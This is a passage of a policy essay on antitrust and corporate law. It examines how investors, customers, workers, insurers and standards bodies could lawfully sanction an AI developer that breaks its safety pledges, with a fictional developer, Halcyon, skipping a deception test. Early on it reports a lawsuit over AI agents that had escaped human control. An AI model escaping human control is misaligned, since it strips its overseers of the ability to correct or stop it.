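Shareholders might also use Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders in a listed company can sue to enforce that duty if they hold 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $97 a share, about 20,600 shares would be enough. In an unlisted company they would need 2%, which is $14.6 billion of shares at OpenAI's reported valuation of $730 billion. But Delaware courts give directors wide discretion over how to balance profit and public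 purpose.

No known lawsuit has been brought by a rival developer or an investor over a broken safety pledge. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a shareholder suit over the use of creative works, images and voiceprints to train AI. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents that had escaped human control. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they asked for court orders, not compensation for shareholders. Anthropic's record share sale came a week later.

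California's suit against OpenAI could be more useful to investors. The state's Attorney General accused the company of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If the state proves that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring, investors could use the same evidence in their own suits.

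### Would investors act together?

Investors find it easier to sue together than to withhold capital together. American courts let a few shareholders sue on behalf of thousands, and lawyers usually take a share of the winnings instead of charging in advance. Shareholders can sue without giving up a profitable investment, whereas a fund that refuses to buy shares loses the profit while other funds take its place. Suing together also carries little antitrust risk, while funds would need legal advice before agreeing not to invest.

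However, a company's current shareholders pay much of any settlement, unless its insurer does. Investors also care about a breach only if it costs them money. If a developer skips a promised test, releases its model early and causes no accident, its shareholders may profit and will have no loss to sue over. If the breach leads to a disaster, they may have a strong case, but the lawsuit will come too late to prevent the harm.

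## When is a joint refusal to deal lawful?

American law lets a company refuse to do business with almost anyone, as long as it decides alone. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1919 in a case about Colgate, which had stopped supplying shops that undercut its suggested prices. A bank can therefore stop serving OpenAI over a broken pledge, and so can Amazon if its contract allows.

A joint refusal to deal, or group boycott, can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

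The target can sue for three times its losses and collect the whole sum from any one member. Suppose 40 hospitals and banks together withhold $50 million a month from a developer for three months, and half of that would have been profit. The developer loses $75 million and can claim $225 million. A hospital that had to pay it all would have no right to make the other 39 contribute. A 1% chance of having to pay it all is an expected loss of $2.25 million, more than the $2 million that leaving cost each customer in the earlier example.

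### Four Supreme Court cases

The Fashion Originators' Guild of America ran a scheme much like a sanctioning coalition in the 1930s. Its members designed expensive dresses, which other manufacturers copied and sold for less. The members agreed not to supply any shop that stocked copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops, heard appeals and fined members who broke the boycott. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The arrangement would have passed most of the five tests, but the Supreme Court ruled it illegal in 1941. The guild wanted to prove that copying was harmful, but the Court held that such proof would not have made the boycott legal. The Court also objected to a private group acting as "an extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals.

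The U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient in Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985). About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest owned a purchasing cooperative, which expelled one of them without a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed in order to compete. On the same basis, a purchasing group for AI models could probably expel a member that broke its rules. But if the rule was "don't buy from OpenAI", a court would also examine the rule itself.

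The third case, FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), concerned about 100 lawyers in Washington who defended poor people for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In 1983 they refused new cases until the city paid more, and it gave in within two weeks. The Court found the boycott illegal per se because competitors had agreed to withhold their services to raise their own price, even though better pay might well have meant better legal help for the poor.

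Political boycotts have much stronger protection. In 1966 black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants after local leaders refused their demands, which included desegregation and the hiring of black police officers. The merchants sued and won $1.25 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award in NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), holding that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the Court's opinions in this case and the lawyers' case. He distinguished them by the participants' goals, since the boycotters sought equal rights and the lawyers sought higher fees for themselves.

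People who cancel ChatGPT as part of QuitGPT are in a similar position to the residents of Port Gibson. The comparison is less clear for businesses, because a hospital may sincerely object to a broken safety pledge while also hoping for a cheaper contract. Claiborne also concerned a claim under state law, not the Sherman Act.

A coalition of customers would still have a stronger legal position than the dress designers, who were protecting their own sales from cheaper competitors. In 1986 the Court wrote that the automatic ban on boycotts generally applies when powerful firms pressure suppliers or customers to stop dealing with a competitor. Hospitals and banks don't compete with OpenAI, so a court would probably judge their boycott under the rule of reason. A court might not treat Amazon, Google and Microsoft the same way, because they do compete with OpenAI.

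### Is a safety motive a defence?

Good intentions don't make an illegal boycott legal. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) expects courts to be similarly sceptical of AI developers that agree to stop work, although a judge might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders.

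Antitrust specialists have reasons to keep the rule strict. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous expert opinions, one contributor said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon ask courts to accept other social goals as excuses too.

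The engineers' case leaves open a different argument, which is that customers who jointly refuse to buy could strengthen competition. Buyers usually can't tell whether a developer ran the tests it promised, so a careful developer may gain nothing by running them. If buyers reliably left developers that broke pledges, careful developers would win business, and developers would compete on safety as well as price. A court can weigh that benefit under the rule of reason because it is a benefit to competition. Developers that agreed to pause would find this argument harder to make because they would be limiting what buyers could have.

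No court has ruled on either argument in an AI case, but the first suit has been filed. In September 2026, after the heads of several developers had called for a slowdown, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating one at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

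European law gives more weight to public benefits, though it normally treats a collective boycott as inherently harmful. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a restrictive agreement if it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves some competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies can agree on environmental and social standards, but participation has to be open and nobody can force outsiders to comply. A shared AI safety standard might qualify by analogy, but an agreement to boycott OpenAI probably would not. The Commission can fine participants in an unlawful agreement up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

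### What workers may do

Workers have an antitrust exemption that companies lack. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a hatters' union had violated the Sherman Act by organising a boycott of a hat maker in Danbury, Connecticut, and that individual members could be liable. Congress responded with laws in 1914 and 1932 that protect unions from antitrust suits. The exemption applies when workers pursue their own interests as workers and don't combine with businesses. If OpenAI's researchers organised a walkout, Anthropic could offer them jobs as usual, but if Anthropic helped plan the walkout, the researchers could lose the exemption. The Washington lawyers couldn't use the exemption because they were independent professionals selling a service.

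A separate law, the National Labor Relations Act, protects most private-sector employees from dismissal for acting together over pay or working conditions, even without a union. In 1962, for example, the Supreme Court sided with seven machinists fired for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. But the Act doesn't cover supervisors, so it might not protect the senior researchers a developer would miss most.

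Labor law also generally doesn't protect employees who refuse part of their work while still collecting their pay. Researchers who stopped work on the next model but carried on with everything else would therefore probably be unprotected. They would be safer walking out completely, although the company could then hire permanent replacements. A union contract could give them the right to refuse specific work.

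The researchers would still have to connect the pledge to their own jobs. A promise not to punish staff who report risks to an auditor clearly concerns working conditions. But a promise to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon mainly benefits the public, and a labour board might find it too remote from their work.

### What insurers may do

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally lets insurers cooperate in the business of insurance where states regulate it, because small insurers need to pool data to set accurate prices. But this antitrust exemption doesn't cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation.

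In Hartford Fire v. California (1993), the Supreme Court explained when cooperation becomes a boycott. Nineteen states accused insurers of conspiring to change the standard liability policy, partly to remove cover for pollution. The insurers had allegedly persuaded reinsurers to stop backing the old version. The Court held, five to four, that insurers don't commit a boycott just by agreeing on the terms they will offer, but do if they also refuse a customer unrelated business to make it accept those terms. Some of the states' allegations fitted that description, so the case could continue.

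Insurers might therefore be allowed to agree that every AI liability policy will require a developer to follow its published safety framework. If they also refused to insure the developer's data centres against fire until it fixed a breach of that framework, that would probably be a boycott. An agreement never to insure a particular developer would be legally risky too. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts insurers' standard AI exclusions, was a defendant in Hartford.

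### Legal threats and the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

Eight large insurers and reinsurers, including AXA, Allianz, Munich Re and Swiss Re, founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance under UN auspices in 2021. Members promised to cut the emissions linked to the businesses they insured to net zero by 2050. The alliance eventually grew to about 30 members.

Munich Re left the UN-convened Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in March 2023, saying it could do little jointly without "material antitrust risks", and Zurich followed within days. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the remaining members, asking for information and warning that the alliance might violate antitrust law. AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re and many others soon left. The UN closed the alliance in April 2024 and replaced it with a forum that doesn't require members to set targets.

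No court ruled on whether the insurers' alliance was legal. The attorneys general may have had a weak case, since each member set its own targets. Some insurers probably also had commercial reasons to leave. But members gained little from belonging, so even a modest legal risk was a good reason to leave. An AI coalition formed for the public's benefit would be just as fragile.

### The advertisers' boycott of X

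The World Federation of Advertisers launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. GARM wrote common definitions of harmful content so that companies could keep their advertisements away from it. X sued in August 2024, alleging that advertisers had used GARM to organise a boycott after Elon Musk bought the company. Two days later the federation announced that GARM would stop work because it couldn't afford to fight the case, Webster (2024) reported.

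In March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle in Dallas ruled for the advertisers at the first stage of X Corp's boycott lawsuit. She dismissed the suit, finding that X had not shown any harm under antitrust law (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). She wrote that X's only complaint was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors" (quoted by Simpson Thacher, 2026, the law firm for one of the advertisers). She also noted that X had not accused the advertisers of trying to help another social network corner the market (LegalReader, *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers*, 2026).

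That reasoning would help AI customers, who could make the same argument about leaving OpenAI for Google. But it came more than 19 months after GARM stopped work. In July the federation settled with X and promised not to revive GARM or start anything similar (Engadget, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*, 2026).

The ruling may not survive X's appeal, either. The Justice Department took X's side in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither party, argues that Boyle confused whether the boycott harmed competition with whether X's losses would follow from that harm if it had occurred. The institute thinks they clearly would. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, adds that a boycott can injure a trading partner even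 if none of that partner's competitors takes part. If the appeals court agrees, a sanctioned AI developer will find it easier to sue its former customers.

In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states accused three advertising agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding through GARM and another trade body to set a common "Brand Safety Floor". Websites that fell below it risked losing advertising altogether. The agencies buy space for many clients, and the FTC argued that they should have competed by offering those clients different standards. All three accepted court orders that forbid them to agree on common standards. Omnicom and IPG were already under a similar order as a condition of their merger, and Havas, the last of the six largest agencies, later accepted one, according to the FTC.

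The agencies settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory. But the FTC treated the shared standard itself as the offence, so consultancies that choose AI models for hundreds of clients would run a similarly serious risk if they agreed on a minimum safety standard.

An AI auditor could also attract this kind of attention. The FTC's complaint criticised NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, for promoting the withdrawal of advertising from disfavoured political views. NewsGuard has been fighting the agency's investigation in court, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Courts offer some protection. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked a related investigation of the watchdog Media Matters after finding that "retaliatory animus" motivated it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically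 Motivated Attack* (2025).

### Deciding separately

Customers have safer ways to respond to a breach. Suppose Halcyon, a fictional developer, releases a model without running the deception test that its framework required. An independent auditor publishes the finding on 1 March, and the 40 hospitals and banks all want to stop buying from Halcyon until it runs the test.

Customers could each decide alone whether to leave a developer. Greif's merchants shunned cheats without any agreement, because each expected the others to do so. Antitrust law allows this kind of parallel behaviour. A hospital can read the auditor's report, guess that other customers will leave, and stop buying too. It can also write its own contract to end the purchase if the auditor finds a breach. In 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the automatic ban on boycotts doesn't apply to a single buyer's decision to choose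 one supplier over another.

The customers would have to communicate carefully. In the 1930s the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent identical letters to eight film distributors, asking them to make rival cinemas charge higher prices. Each letter named all eight recipients, and the distributors largely complied. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors without direct evidence of one. If a campaigner wrote to all 40 customers asking them to drop Halcyon together, and they did, Halcyon's lawyers would cite that case. A hospital would be safer if it recorded its own reasons and announced its decision only after making it.

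Courts are also suspicious when a company does something that makes sense only if others have promised to do the same. A bank that uses Halcyon's agents could easily explain leaving because Halcyon skipped a deception test. If the skipped test had concerned biological weapons, a judge might ask why the bank accepted a $2 million cost for so little private benefit. The safest legal route therefore works best for pledges that protect the customer.

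Threshold pledges, deposits and fines for disloyal members were meant to solve this problem, but each is an agreement. Felstead noticed the same difficulty with a joint pause, because the commitments and penalties that would make it work are also evidence of a conspiracy.

### Using a standards body

The customers could let an independent body judge whether developers keep their safety pledges. It would publish a standard, certify developers that met it and withdraw Halcyon's certificate after the auditor's finding. Each hospital could still buy from Halcyon.

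That freedom is essential. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed Radiant Burners, which made gas heaters, to sue the American Gas Association and its members. The association had refused to approve the company's heater, and gas utilities allegedly refused to supply gas for heaters without its seal of approval. Radiant Burners said the tests, which were supposed to measure safety, were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors.

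The body would also have to keep Halcyon's rivals out of the decision. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for a scheme it had not approved. An official on one of the society's committees, who worked for a maker of boiler safety devices, had helped arrange a letter suggesting that a device made by a small competitor, Hydrolevel, was dangerous. The manufacturer's salesmen then used the letter against Hydrolevel. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would face the same risk.

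A safer body would:

- publish its criteria before it examined any developer
- open its standards process to anyone affected
- exclude employees of developers from decisions about certificates
- let Halcyon answer the finding and appeal
- leave customers to decide what to do about it

The body could further reduce its potential liability by notifying the antitrust agencies. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that does this normally owes actual rather than triple damages if it loses a suit over its standards work. This protection doesn't cover the companies that take part. ICLE, a think tank that favours light regulation, has asked the agencies to confirm that they will judge safety standards under the rule of reason if the standards remain open and nondiscriminatory.

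### Asking the government

The 40 customers can also lawfully petition a regulator or a legislature together, even if what they ask for would hurt Halcyon. But the Washington lawyers' case shows that they can't boycott Halcyon in the meantime and defend the boycott as a form of petitioning.

If the customers wanted to act jointly themselves, they could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They would describe the plan, including who would stop buying and when they would resume, and the department would say whether it intended to sue. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption from Congress, and several favoured guidance of this kind. A favourable letter would reassure the customers' lawyers, but it wouldn't stop Halcyon or a state attorney general from suing.

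A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would protect participants better. The government can sponsor such an agreement to meet a threat to national defence, and officials supervise the meetings. Participants who follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it for one skipped test would be a stretch, though perhaps not if the test concerned biological weapons.

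A law that let a regulator suspend Halcyon's model would protect the customers best, because they would then be following the regulator's order rather than an agreement among themselves.

Government help was hard to get in 2026. In February, the FTC and the Justice Department asked for views on new guidance for business collaborations. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, mainly so that companies could share information. That is much less than permission to boycott. Developers then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration used that term to mean an attempt to keep out competitors. Critics of the administration on the left also objected, and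 Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

Officials had good reason to distrust companies that wanted permission to limit competition among themselves. Halcyon's customers would be asking for narrower permission, because their boycott would punish one documented breach and Halcyon could end the boycott by running the test.
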